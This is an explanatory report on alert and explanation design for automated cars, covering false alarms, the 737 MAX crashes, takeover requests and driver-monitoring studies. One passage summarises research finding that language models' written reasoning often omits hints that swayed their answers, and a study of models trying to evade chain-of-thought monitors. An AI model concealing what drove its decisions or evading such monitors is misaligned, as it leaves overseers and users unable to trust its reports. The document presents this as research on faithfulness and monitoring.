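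Adding a second detector looks like by far the best option, but only because the example assumes that the two detectors never make mistakes for the same reason. Heavy rain can affect a camera and a radar at the same time. The second detector also costs money, and requiring both to agree before the car gives an alert doubles the number of missed dangers. If either detector could trigger an alert, the car would miss almost nothing but would give nearly twice as many false alarms.

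The table omits making the alert quieter because that changes none of the numbers. A quieter alert annoys the driver less when it is false, but it also makes the 95 real alerts easier to miss.

The car could also adjust its alert threshold to the conditions, using the sensitive setting in fog and the higher threshold in clear weather. If one minute in 20 is dangerous in fog, 83% of the original detector's alerts in fog will be real. The higher threshold would, however, miss more of the dangers that arise on a clear day. The car could also use a weak signal for low-confidence detections and a loud one for high-confidence detections. That works for a Level 2 driver who is watching the road, but a Level 3 driver may not notice the weak signal.

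### Several alerts with one cause

Alerts can also mislead when something really is wrong. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors read far too high. Software called MCAS, which used only that sensor, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

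The same bad reading set off other alerts. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall. Messages warned that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, because the aircraft uses the angle of attack to correct both measurements. On the Lion Air flight, a light also indicated a problem in the system that makes the controls feel heavier at speed. None of these alerts named the sensor, and a crew could easily take them for separate faults, each with its own checklist. Meanwhile, the pilots had to keep pulling against MCAS.

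In a 2019 recommendation report, the NTSB examined Boeing's safety assessment. Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the tail surface by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause this or the other alerts that failure would produce. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to deal with, without the confusing set of symptoms that the accident crews faced. The NTSB's recommendations included standards for diagnostic tools that would show pilots more clearly what had failed and what to deal with first.

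The "AOA DISAGREE" alert would have pointed to the cause, but it did not work on either of the aircraft that crashed. It was supposed to appear on every 737 MAX when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. By mistake, the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which about four-fifths of the fleet did not have. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and left the correction for a later software update.

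Investigators thought the missing alert mattered, but they did not find that a working alert would have prevented either crash. The Indonesian (2019) and Ethiopian (2022) final reports both list the missing alert as a contributing factor, which in accident investigation means something whose removal would have made the accident less likely. The Indonesian report, which lists nine such factors, includes the alert because of its role in maintenance. The same aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. Because the message did not appear, that crew could not report it, and engineers could not use it to help find the badly calibrated sensor.

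It is hard to say how much the message would have helped the pilots in the air. It would have shown them the cause but not the action they needed to take, which was to switch off the electric trim before the aircraft got out of control. The crew on the previous Lion Air flight did this and landed safely without the message.

A car can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If its radar fails, it may lose its cruise control, collision warning and automatic braking, and a separate message for each would look like three faults. A single message, such as "Radar failed. Brake manually," shows the driver what failed and what to do. The car can list the other effects once she has taken over.

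### A complete alert sequence

The following sequence is an untested example for a Level 3 car travelling at 120 km/h. A map service has reported that the lane markings end at roadworks 1,000 metres ahead, and the driver is watching a film on the car's screen.

| Time | Distance left | Signal | Message | What the car does if she doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1,000 m | Soft tone | "Roadworks in 30 seconds: get ready to drive" | Keeps driving |
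| 10 s | 667 m | The film stops; repeated tone and seat vibration | "Take over: lane markings end" | Keeps driving |
| 15 s | 500 m | Louder, faster tone; the message is also spoken | "Take over now" | Keeps driving |
| 20 s | 333 m | As before, with hazard lights | "Car is stopping: take over" | Brakes at 2 m/s² in its lane |
| 37 s | 55 m | Hazard lights stay on | "Stopped: calling for help" | Stays stopped and calls for help |

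The designer has to work backwards from the last row. Braking gently from 120 km/h takes 278 metres, so the car must start braking at least that far from the roadworks. Starting at 333 metres leaves a small margin and gives the driver 10 seconds between the actual request and the start of braking, which is plenty for most people. A slower driver can still take over while the car is braking. 15 seconds after the request, it will be travelling at 84 km/h.

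The driver can respond to a takeover request by steering, pressing a pedal, or putting both hands on the wheel and looking at the road for a second. The design includes the third option because most drivers surveyed by Kim and colleagues expected to take over that way. A falling tone and the words "You are driving" then confirm that she controls both steering and speed. The car keeps control until then, unlike the car in the AAA Foundation's experiment.

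Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous because another vehicle may hit the car from behind. The car should stop on the hard shoulder instead if there is one and it can still detect the traffic beside it. Stopping in the lane is still better than driving into roadworks with nobody steering, but it is a last resort, and the three earlier stages are meant to make it rare.

If the map is out of date and there are no roadworks, the driver has missed part of her film. That does little harm if it happens occasionally, but if it happened every day, she would start to ignore the first message, and perhaps the second.

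Many malfunctions happen with less than 30 seconds' notice. If the lane markings disappear without warning, the car should skip the steps in the first three rows, show "Steer now: no lane markings", and start braking as the alarm sounds. It can hold its last known path for a moment or follow the vehicle ahead, but neither is reliable for long.

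## Explaining what the system is doing and why

A message from an automated system can describe what the system is doing ("braking"), why it is doing it ("obstacle ahead") or what the user should do ("be ready to steer"). Many warnings do none of these clearly. Suppose a car can't detect the lane markings at roadworks and displays "Lane assist unavailable". The driver has to remember what lane assist does, guess why it has stopped, and work out that she must now steer.

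A designer could rewrite this message in three ways:

| Type | Message | What the driver still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| What | "Car is not steering" | Why it stopped, and whether it will start again by itself |
| Why | "No lane markings" | Whether the car can cope without them |
| Action | "Steer now" | What went wrong, and when she can hand the steering back |

A reason is the riskiest of the three to give alone. *The Effects of Transparency and Reliability of In-Vehicle Intelligent Agents* (Zang and Jeon, 2022) points out that a driver who hears only "an obstacle ahead" might expect the car to deal with it when she needs to act herself.

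When an automated car malfunctions, its message should give the action first, so that the driver can start steering before she has read the rest. The five-word message "Steer now: no lane markings" gives the action and then the reason. It doesn't need to say what the car is doing, because an instruction to steer implies that the car has stopped steering.

This order works only if the system can determine what the user should do. The car should not recommend a manoeuvre it cannot check, as with the arrow that advised drivers to change lanes, but it can still prompt the driver to take the wheel.

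### The Stanford braking experiment

In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) compared messages about what a car was doing with messages about why, using a driving simulator at Stanford University. The 64 participants, all students, drove 12 kilometres through a city, through its suburbs and along a motorway. They steered, but the car braked by itself when a collision was imminent, for example when a pedestrian stepped into the road.

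Three of the four groups heard a voice message about a second before the car braked. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call a "how" message. Another heard "Obstacle ahead", and the third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead".

Drivers felt best about "Obstacle ahead" and worst about the combined message. Those who heard a reason, alone or in the combined message, also rated the car higher on a scale combining how intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable it seemed.

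Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" ran over the edge of the road an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard the combined message, the lowest average of any group. Among drivers who did not hear that the car was braking, hearing the reason made no difference, so "Obstacle ahead", the most popular message, was no safer than silence on this measure.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they became passive even about steering, which the car did not control. Adding the reason for braking drew their attention back to the road. But it also gave them two things to think about at once, which may have made them anxious.

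This is plausible, though the researchers did not measure mental workload. The length of the message may also have mattered. At 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes 0.8 seconds and the combined message takes 2.8 seconds, so the brakes would have come on while the combined message was still playing.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its conclusions suggest, for several reasons:

- The researchers measured driving in six ways, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions. The reported statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.011. A common correction for testing six measures would require a value below 0.008.
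- They say they scored emotions so that a higher number meant a better feeling, yet the group they describe as feeling worst has the highest score. The numbers make sense only if a higher score meant a worse feeling.
- The automatic braking always worked, so nobody had to recover from a malfunction.

Koo and colleagues recommend telling drivers both what the car is doing and why in critical situations, and only why in others. Their results support the more modest conclusion that "Car is braking" is a poor message by itself. They did not test instructions, which drivers need most when the car can't complete an action itself.

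Preference is an unreliable guide to what messages should say in other experiments too. In *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving*, Wang (2024) tested three speaking assistants on 39 drivers. The drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards. At Stanford, by contrast, the most popular message was short. A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer survey could therefore make them too long or too short.

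### When the explanations are sometimes wrong

Researchers at Virginia Tech have run several simulator experiments on in-vehicle agents, which are voices or small robots that talk to the driver. In these experiments, "reliable" means that the agent's statements are accurate, not that the car drives well.

*When more is less* reports a study in which 48 drivers used a simulated Level 3 car. Each driver heard a low, medium or high level of information from an agent that was reliable in one condition and less reliable in the other. Drivers rated the reliable agent as more accurate and quicker to respond, but they took longer to take control of the car when they had it.

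Drivers who received the medium level of information had more confidence in the agent's competence, a lower workload and better situation awareness, but only when the agent was reliable. In *The Effects of System Transparency and Reliability on Drivers' Perception and Performance*, a master's thesis that appears to cover the same experiment, Zang (2023) based the agent's scripts on the three-level transparency model. Adding a level of that model to a display may therefore do little good if some of the added information is wrong.

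The longer takeover times could mean that drivers became complacent with an agent they had found accurate, or that they listened to the whole message because it was worth hearing. Neither is necessarily dangerous, since drivers tend to take over more slowly when they have more time to do so.

A similar experiment produced the opposite result. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* (Taylor, Wang and Jeon, 2023) compared 15 drivers whose agent was always accurate with 15 whose agent got one in three pieces of information wrong. Drivers with the accurate agent took over in 1.54 seconds on average, compared with 2.45 seconds for the others. The researchers think that drivers who had heard wrong information checked the road for confirmation before acting.

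Both explanations could be right. A driver who trusts the agent may see no need to hurry, and one who distrusts it may pause to check. The study designs also differed, in that each of the 48 drivers used both agents and could compare them, while each of the 30 used only one. The slower drivers did not necessarily do worse, because it is sensible to check the road after a doubtful message if there is time.

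### Explaining automatically or on request

Taylor and colleagues also compared two ways of giving the same information. A proactive agent stated the event or instruction together with the reason. An on-demand agent stated only the event or instruction, and the driver could say "more information" up to twice to hear the rest.

Whether the agent gave information proactively or only when asked made no significant difference to takeover time. Of the 30 drivers, 18 preferred the proactive agent. The rest liked the on-request agent's shorter messages and the sense of control it gave them. Some participants thought having to ask could be dangerous when time was short, and nine drivers never asked for anything.

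Drivers whose on-demand agent was inaccurate obeyed fewer takeover requests than those whose on-demand agent was accurate. Taylor and colleagues take this as a sign that full explanations can make people trust an inaccurate agent too much. But the 30 drivers ignored only nine requests in total, so the finding depends on very few decisions. Drivers with an inaccurate agent also reached a higher top speed after taking over when the agent was proactive, about 90 km/h compared with 85. The researchers suggest that the explanations had made these drivers more confident.

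The order of the drives complicates these comparisons. Everyone drove with the proactive agent first, because the researchers wanted them to know what they could later ask for. By the second drive, people had practised taking over, which normally makes them faster, so practice could have hidden a delay caused by the on-demand agent. People had also heard explanations of similar events, which gave them less reason to ask.

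Zang and Jeon's earlier experiment used the same fixed order and also found no significant effect on takeover time. Of the 25 drivers they analysed, 84% preferred the proactive agent, and drivers used less than a fifth of their chances to ask for more information. One driver who preferred it explained, "I want to confirm if the system detects the situation correctly." Giving a reason is useful for this during a malfunction, because a driver can check "no lane markings" by looking at the road.

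### Adding a reason to a takeover request

If a driver has to act anyway, a short reason might help her act sooner. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Transparency and Message Framing on Drivers’ Subjective Perceptions and Behaviors*, tested this with 31 people aged 21 to 26. As they approached an accident, with about seven seconds to respond, they received one of four messages:

| | Emphasis on the benefit | Emphasis on the danger |
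|---|---|---|
| With a reason | "An accident ahead, slowing down = fewer collisions" | "An accident ahead, not slowing down = more collisions" |
| Without a reason | "Slowing down = fewer collisions" | "Not slowing down = more collisions" |

Drivers responded about 0.88 seconds sooner when the message mentioned the accident, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.6 seconds. Emphasising the danger did not make drivers significantly faster, but it irritated them more and made them like the message less, so designers have little reason to emphasise it.

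A detail of the method casts doubt on the time saved by giving drivers a reason. According to the article, when the message gave no reason, an experimenter pressed the brake as it appeared, to imitate automatic braking. If this did not also happen in the other condition, drivers given no reason had less need to brake, which could explain some of their delay. The messages were also odd takeover requests, since none of them told the driver to take over. A message such as "Brake now: accident ahead" would have been a more useful test.

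### When to explain

A system can explain an action before, during or after it, or when the user asks. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared several of these options with 32 people in a simulated Level 4 car, which never needed them to take over. On one drive, the car explained each unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it explained within a second after acting. On a third, it asked permission first, and on a fourth, it explained nothing.

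People gave the highest trust ratings to the car that explained beforehand. Explaining afterwards was no better than saying nothing, and the timing had no significant effect on anxiety or workload. Asking for permission did not raise trust ratings either, perhaps because people thought a car that had to ask was less intelligent. However, when people ranked the four drives by trust, they put the car that asked for permission roughly level with the one that explained beforehand.

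Each drive had its own set of events, which may account for part of the difference. For example, the drive with explanations afterwards included an abruptly stopped truck, which may be more alarming than an oversized vehicle. Nobody had to take over, so the experiment measured how passengers felt about the car, not whether they could recover from a malfunction.

For recovery, the value of each option depends on how much time is left:

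| When | Example | Value during the malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "Lane markings end in 30 seconds" | Helps if the car can predict the problem |
| As it happens | "Steer now: no lane markings" | Helps if the message is short |
| On request | The driver asks why the car has slowed down | Helps only while the car is still driving safely |
| Afterwards | "You had to steer because the lane markings had worn away" | None, but it may help her next time |

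Explaining an event afterwards can help people avoid repeating a mistake, though this is easy to neglect because the explanation comes too late to prevent the event itself. Drivers in the Gothenburg test switched off Level 2 by accident and could not work out what they had done, so they were likely to do it again. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and others in which explanations after a takeover request did not significantly increase trust, but improved people's understanding of the system and of why they had needed to take over. That understanding is more useful than increased trust to a driver who will encounter more roadworks.

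The car should wait until the driver has the situation under control before explaining what it is doing and why, and could save the details until she parks. One session in a simulator may not show much of the benefit of these explanations. Seven experts Wang interviewed stressed that people come to understand an automated car gradually, by using it and looking back on what happened.

### Whether the stated reason is the real cause

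So far, these explanations have mostly been scripts that researchers wrote for events they had planned. A real car has to produce its own explanations, which may be plausible but wrong. If a car brakes and displays "obstacle ahead", the obstacle caused the braking only if the car would not have braked without it. Engineers can check this by replaying the sensor recording in a simulation with the obstacle removed. If the car still brakes, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

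The reason for a system's action is easiest to find in a rule-based controller, because an engineer has written down the conditions under which it acts. Suppose a car has a rule to brake when the time to collision falls below two seconds. The car is closing at 10 metres per second on an object 18 metres away, which leaves 1.8 seconds, so it brakes. The software can record which rule applied and generate an explanation from that record.

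Such a message accurately describes the controller but may be wrong about the road. If the radar has misidentified a metal drain cover as a vehicle, the rule did cause the braking, but there is no obstacle. "Braking: radar detects obstacle" is more accurate and hints to the driver that the radar could be wrong. Two rules can also apply at once, such as when the car approaches both an obstacle and a lower speed limit. The software then has to record both, or the message will give only one of the reasons.

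Engineers train a learned model on examples instead of giving it a list of rules. Its decisions come from calculations with millions or billions of numbers that individually mean nothing to a person. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a model that learns to drive from recordings of human drivers, in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The model can learn to brake whenever the light is on, whether or not there is a pedestrian. The explanation "pedestrian ahead" would fit every braking event in the recordings, but it would be false, and the car would fail to stop for a pedestrian when the light was off.

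Real cars are hard to diagnose even without a trap like this. Wang's experts said that different sensors can lead to different decisions, so even engineers may have difficulty tracing a decision to its cause. They also worried that manufacturers would treat explanations as a "get out of jail free card" by arguing that an informed driver should have prevented the crash.

When a model describes its reasoning in words, it may leave out something that influenced its decision. Developers such as Wayve and Nvidia have used methods from language models to build driving models that give such descriptions. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek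 R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

A model's written reasoning seems to be more informative when the model needs it to solve the problem. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), from Google DeepMind, found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on tasks that required them to write out intermediate steps. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. A car that brakes within half a second probably hasn't reasoned in writing first, so an explanation it produces afterwards deserves more suspicion than a plan it wrote before acting.

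Wrong explanations also affect how people judge the driving. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2024) varied the accuracy of a simulated car's explanations for 232 people while keeping its driving identical. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less confident in its ability to drive, and more serious errors had a larger effect. Even when every explanation was right, comfort was middling to low, according to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), which reports the results in more detail.

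That loss of confidence could be useful if a bad explanation is a sign of bad perception. A car that describes a lorry as a bridge may soon do something dangerous. But if a separate program writes the explanations, the mistake may not indicate a fault in the driving system. A fluent but false explanation is more worrying because it could make people trust a car that is driving badly, particularly if they can't see enough of the road to notice the error. Kaufman and Kirsh did not test this.

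If engineers can't establish why a car's learned model acted as it did, the display should say what the car has detected and what the driver must do, without claiming that the detection caused the car's action. "Steer now" is the right instruction whenever the car has stopped steering, whatever the reason. "No lane markings detected" is accurate if the detector has lost them. "Car stopped steering because there are no lane markings" should appear only if engineers have checked that the car would have kept steering if it had detected them.

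## Helping users catch failures the system has missed

In a silent failure, such as when the cameras miss a pedestrian, the car can't warn its driver. She may still see him, but she doesn't know what the car has detected or what it is about to do. A display can show her both all the time, so she can compare what the car has detected with what she sees.

### Displaying what the car detects and plans

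An object display draws a box around each thing the car has detected, for example by projecting it onto the windscreen. A path display draws a line along the road showing the car's planned path for the next few seconds and where it will stop. Together, the two displays help the driver distinguish four situations, shown here for a pedestrian on a crossing.

| Is he marked? | Does the planned path avoid him? | What this means | What the driver should do |
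|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The car has detected him and plans to stop or go round him | Keep watching |
| Yes | No | The car has detected him but has no plan to avoid him | Brake |
| No | Yes | The car has missed him but is stopping for something else, such as a red light | Be ready to brake if the car sets off again |
| No | No | The car has missed him and is heading for him | Brake |

In this table, the driver must brake whenever the path fails to avoid the pedestrian, whether or not the pedestrian has a box. This is a reason to show the path if there is room for only one display.

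A path display may also give drivers information about the car's course that they lose when they stop steering. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* reports that people looked further ahead along the road when the car was steering, possibly because they were less certain of its course than when they steered and could predict it from their own movements.

The line has to be long enough for the driver to act on it. It must cover her takeover time plus the time the car would take to travel its braking distance at its current speed, or t + v/(2a). With the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is 3.9 seconds at 50 km/h and 5.5 seconds at 120 km/h. So a line that covers the next five seconds is long enough for an average driver in town but too short on a motorway.

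Some silent failures would not show up on either display. If the car misjudges the distance to a lorry, the box around the lorry still looks right. If the brakes don't respond, both displays show a sensible plan that the car can't carry out. The displays must also use the same data as the car's planning software. Otherwise, a display could mark a pedestrian the software has ignored.

### What this demands of the driver

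A display that draws boxes around the objects a car has detected can't point the driver to a pedestrian the car has missed. She has to find him herself and then notice that he has no box, which is harder than noticing a box. The display might even make missed hazards easier to overlook, by drawing her eyes to the things the car has already detected. Its main benefit comes after she has seen the pedestrian, because she can learn from the missing box that the car hasn't detected him, without waiting to see whether it brakes.

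She would also be checking for something that rarely happens. Suppose a car passes 200 pedestrians an hour in town and fails to mark one in 10,000. She would see one unmarked pedestrian every 50 hours of town driving, and he would almost always be standing safely on the pavement. Bainbridge's point about vigilance applies here too.

Even without this extra task, supervising drivers tend to respond late. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a Level 2 car began responding to hazards significantly later than when they drove manually, and had less time left before a collision.

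These displays can therefore help a Level 2 driver who is already watching the road, but not a Level 3 driver who is watching a film.

### An experiment with six silent failures

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested both types of display on 48 drivers in a simulator. Twelve drivers used each of the four versions below, half in daylight and half at night.

| Version | In normal driving | During a silent failure |
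|---|---|---|
| No display | Nothing | Nothing |
| Objects | Coloured boxes and labels on pedestrians, vehicles and signs | The hazard has no box |
| Planned path | A green line covering the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded stopping zone | The line runs through the hazard |
| Objects and path | Both | The box is missing, the line runs through the hazard, or both |

Each driver met six silent failures on a city route. Three hazards were in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. The other three, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car, were hidden at first. Drivers had 8 to 15 seconds to respond after the first visible cue, and the car never prompted them to take over.

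After each failure, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt. Awareness averaged 5.2, and the highest rating was 7. Awareness was 0.61 points higher with the object display than with no display. Adding the planned path to the object display seemed to undo most of this benefit, as awareness was 0.45 points lower with both than with objects alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display was too cluttered, though they did not measure workload.

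Showing the planned path raised trust. Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 46. Drivers who saw the path trusted the car about 16 points more than those with no display, and drivers who saw the path and the objects about 21 points more. Wang and colleagues present this as an advantage of showing the car's intentions. Yet the drivers gave these ratings just after the car had failed, and in many cases after its display had shown it heading for the hazard. If they were rating the car's driving, the display raised their trust when it should have lowered it. A more favorable interpretation is that they trusted the car and the display together, and a car that shows where it is about to go wrong is safer to supervise than one that doesn't.

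Drivers took over in about 85% of recorded cases, and the type of display had no significant effect on whether they did. But the odds of a takeover were roughly 15 times higher by day than at night, and about 9 times higher when the hazard was in plain view.

The criterion for a successful takeover was also lenient. Drivers only had to turn the wheel more than 10 degrees or press the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way in the seconds before the collision. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. On average, drivers did this about 1.1 seconds before the collision. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² must start braking about 1.2 seconds before it would reach an obstacle to stop in time, so some of the successful takeovers would probably have ended in a crash on a real road. The researchers classed takeovers at other times as errors but did not analyse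 them, so it is unclear whether any display made people intervene when nothing was wrong.

All the drivers had practised on a silent failure beforehand, using their assigned display, so they knew that the car could miss things and what a miss would look like. They then faced six more silent failures in a single drive. At best, the experiment shows how well people use these displays when they expect a failure.

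The paper has some internal contradictions too:

- With 48 drivers and six failures each, there should be 288 outcomes. A summary table lists 218, while some of the regressions appear to use more.
- According to the results, awareness was 0.25 points lower at night. The discussion and conclusion say it was higher, and describe this as a "night-time vigilance effect".

The tables support the first version of the night-time result. Muscle sensors showed that drivers were more likely at night to tense an arm or leg in preparation, so they may have been more on edge. But they took over less often and later, so a designer shouldn't count on darkness to make drivers better supervisors.

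### Did awareness improve the takeovers?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the displays helped drivers take over by making them more aware of the situation. They base this on a path analysis, a statistical model that splits each display's effect into two parts. The indirect effect occurs because the display raises awareness and more aware drivers take over more often. The direct effect is the rest. In the table, a positive number means more takeovers, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

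| Display, compared with none | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Objects and path | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

The three indirect effects were statistically significant, but the direct effects were not. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the displays worked mainly through awareness. But for the planned path, the direct and indirect effects almost exactly cancel out. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that drivers shown the planned path felt more aware but were no more likely to take over.

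The plausible range for the direct effect of the path is wide, from about −1.0 to 0.3, so the path may have helped or done harm. An indirect effect can be real even if the overall effect is not significant, particularly in a small experiment. Still, a designer choosing a display needs to know the overall effect, and the significant results in the paper don't establish one.

A more basic problem is that drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they already knew the outcome. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian will probably rate her awareness higher than one who has just hit him. Awareness may have improved takeovers, but good takeovers could also have raised the awareness ratings. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, because the researchers could randomly assign the displays but not awareness. They acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

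They also recorded drivers' brain activity during the events. Drivers who later reported more awareness had less alpha activity towards the back of the head, a pattern usually associated with visual attention. This suggests the ratings were not pure hindsight, though the model containing this result explained only about 5% of the variation in alpha activity.

It is unclear whether showing the planned path raised awareness. The statistical path analysis found that it did, but in simpler comparisons between groups, only the object display produced significantly higher awareness than no display. The paper concludes that the planned path improved only trust.

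The case for showing the planned path may be stronger than this experiment suggests. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Jung and others in which projecting a Level 2 car's path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. The object display has the largest sum in the table, but that result came from a simulator, with drivers who were expecting trouble.

### Telling drivers about the limits beforehand

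A simpler approach is to tell drivers what the car can't do before they set off, as owner's manuals are meant to. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, in *Should I take over?*, tested whether this information helps. They showed 28 people videos of a partially automated car driving through a city and asked them to press a button whenever they would have taken over. One group had received a description of the system, including its limits, and the other had received nothing. The researchers had used the same description to decide which situations required a takeover, so responding correctly depended partly on knowing the system.

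The description did not seem to help people make the right decision, which is surprising because the second group was marked against a document it had never seen. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and pressing a button during a video is different from taking over a car. Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that drivers may need support in the car, suited to their situation.

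Knowing a system's limits seems to help when drivers can recognise the situation as it develops. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify certain predictable failures. As one of these approached, the drivers changed how they monitored the car, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than in unpredictable failures. All 16 had the training, so the comparison can't show how much it contributed, and some failures may be easier to see coming even without training.

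Kraus (2019), in *The More You Know*, studied how such information affects trust. In the second of two simulator experiments, 47 people played Angry Birds while the car drove itself on a motorway. Some learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and make the car stop, and they experienced such a stop in a practice drive. The others were told only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, and these are the averages for the 23 people whose car then malfunctioned.

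| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | At the next rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told little | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Told about the cause and shown a stop | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust dipped significantly in the first group but not in the second. This doesn't show that the groups differed, because the analysis tested each one separately and they had only 11 and 12 members. The second group had both the explanation and the practice, so either could have caused any difference. Practice may matter more, since Walker and colleagues treat malfunctions and recovery from them as a fundamental part of the experience that calibrates trust.

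The experiment doesn't show that either group would have coped with a silent failure. The car announced the malfunction and pulled over by itself, and the researchers measured trust but not recovery. Kraus and his co-authors are encouraged that hearing about the car's weaknesses did not significantly lower people's initial trust. Their view is reasonable for a car that stops safely whenever its sensors malfunction. If the car could also fail silently, the same result would be a worrying sign that people had taken little notice of the information.

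Trust also recovered quickly in the group that was told little. By the end of the drive, people who had experienced the malfunction trusted the car about as much as people who hadn't. So one failure may not keep a driver watchful for long.

### Drivers who saw the hazard and still crashed

Troubling evidence on silent failures comes from a test track in Sweden. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had 106 Volvo employees supervise a car that followed another at up to 70 km/h. The supervised car drove almost faultlessly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead.

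In the first of three experiments, the car braked for the obstacle by itself. In the other two, it neither braked nor gave a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed.

| | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 16 | 60 |
| Information beforehand | A two-page manual on the driver's role and the car's limits | A 30-minute lesson with videos, which said that the car did not detect objects on the road |
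| Reminders during the drive | To watch the road | To watch the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel |
| Crashed | 5 (31%) | 16 (27%) |

The reminders got drivers to keep their eyes on the road and, when asked, their hands on the wheel. But 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who didn't have to, so holding the wheel gave no detectable protection.

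Many of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it wouldn't. They rated their trust in it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, while the others rated theirs at 3.8. These ratings were also given afterwards, and a driver who has just hit something may exaggerate her trust to explain why she did nothing. But the explanation fits the short time available. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 32 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². That leaves the driver 1.4 seconds to start braking. If she waits any longer to see what the car will do, she can't stop in time, though she may still be able to steer round the obstacle.

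In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the rubbish bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers let it drift, and five later hit the bag. Like the quick recovery of trust in the Ulm simulator, this suggests that seeing one mistake is not enough to make people expect another.

The claim that drivers crashed with their eyes on the hazard is slightly oversimplified. In the third experiment, 38% of those who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who didn't crash, so inattention probably played some part. The setting may also have made drivers passive, since they were on a closed track with test leaders in the car, and some thought hitting the target would be harmless. The 28% should not be taken as an estimate of what would happen on a public road.

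The experiments show that a driver can be aware of the obstacle and still be wrong about what the car will do. Drivers had been taught about this limit up to two weeks earlier, but half an hour of faultless driving by the car seems to have influenced them more than the lesson. Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either cope without the driver or make it unmistakable that she has to drive along with it at all times.

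Displaying the car's planned path addresses this mistake more directly than a reminder or a lesson. As soon as the car in front swerved, the driver would see the line running straight through the bag, and she wouldn't have to wait to find out whether her car would act. But she would have 1.4 seconds to trust the line over half an hour of experience with the car. Neither study shows whether a driver would do this, because the drivers in Volvo's test had no such display and those in the six-failure experiment had already practised on a failure.

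## Testing whether a design improves recovery

An experiment could show whether a planned-path display would have stopped the drivers who watched the rubbish bag approach from hitting it. The researchers should make five decisions before recruiting anyone, because once they have the results, they can easily find some measure on which the new display did well.

| Decision | Choice for this display | Mistake it prevents |
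|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | After 30 minutes of faultless driving, the car ahead swerves and reveals an object that the automation has missed | Testing people who are waiting for a failure |
| Comparison | A display that shows only which functions are on, with the same instructions and practice | Crediting the line on the road with the effect of a better lesson |
| Users | Drivers of all ages, including some who drive little, and no employees | Testing only people who are unusually good at it |
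| Recovery | The driver misses the object, hits nothing else, stays on the road and is driving steadily ten seconds later | Counting a touch on the brake as a success |
| Result that rejects the display | Recovery is not significantly higher when the display works, or is lower overall once the team allows for how often the display will be wrong | Keeping the display because drivers like it |

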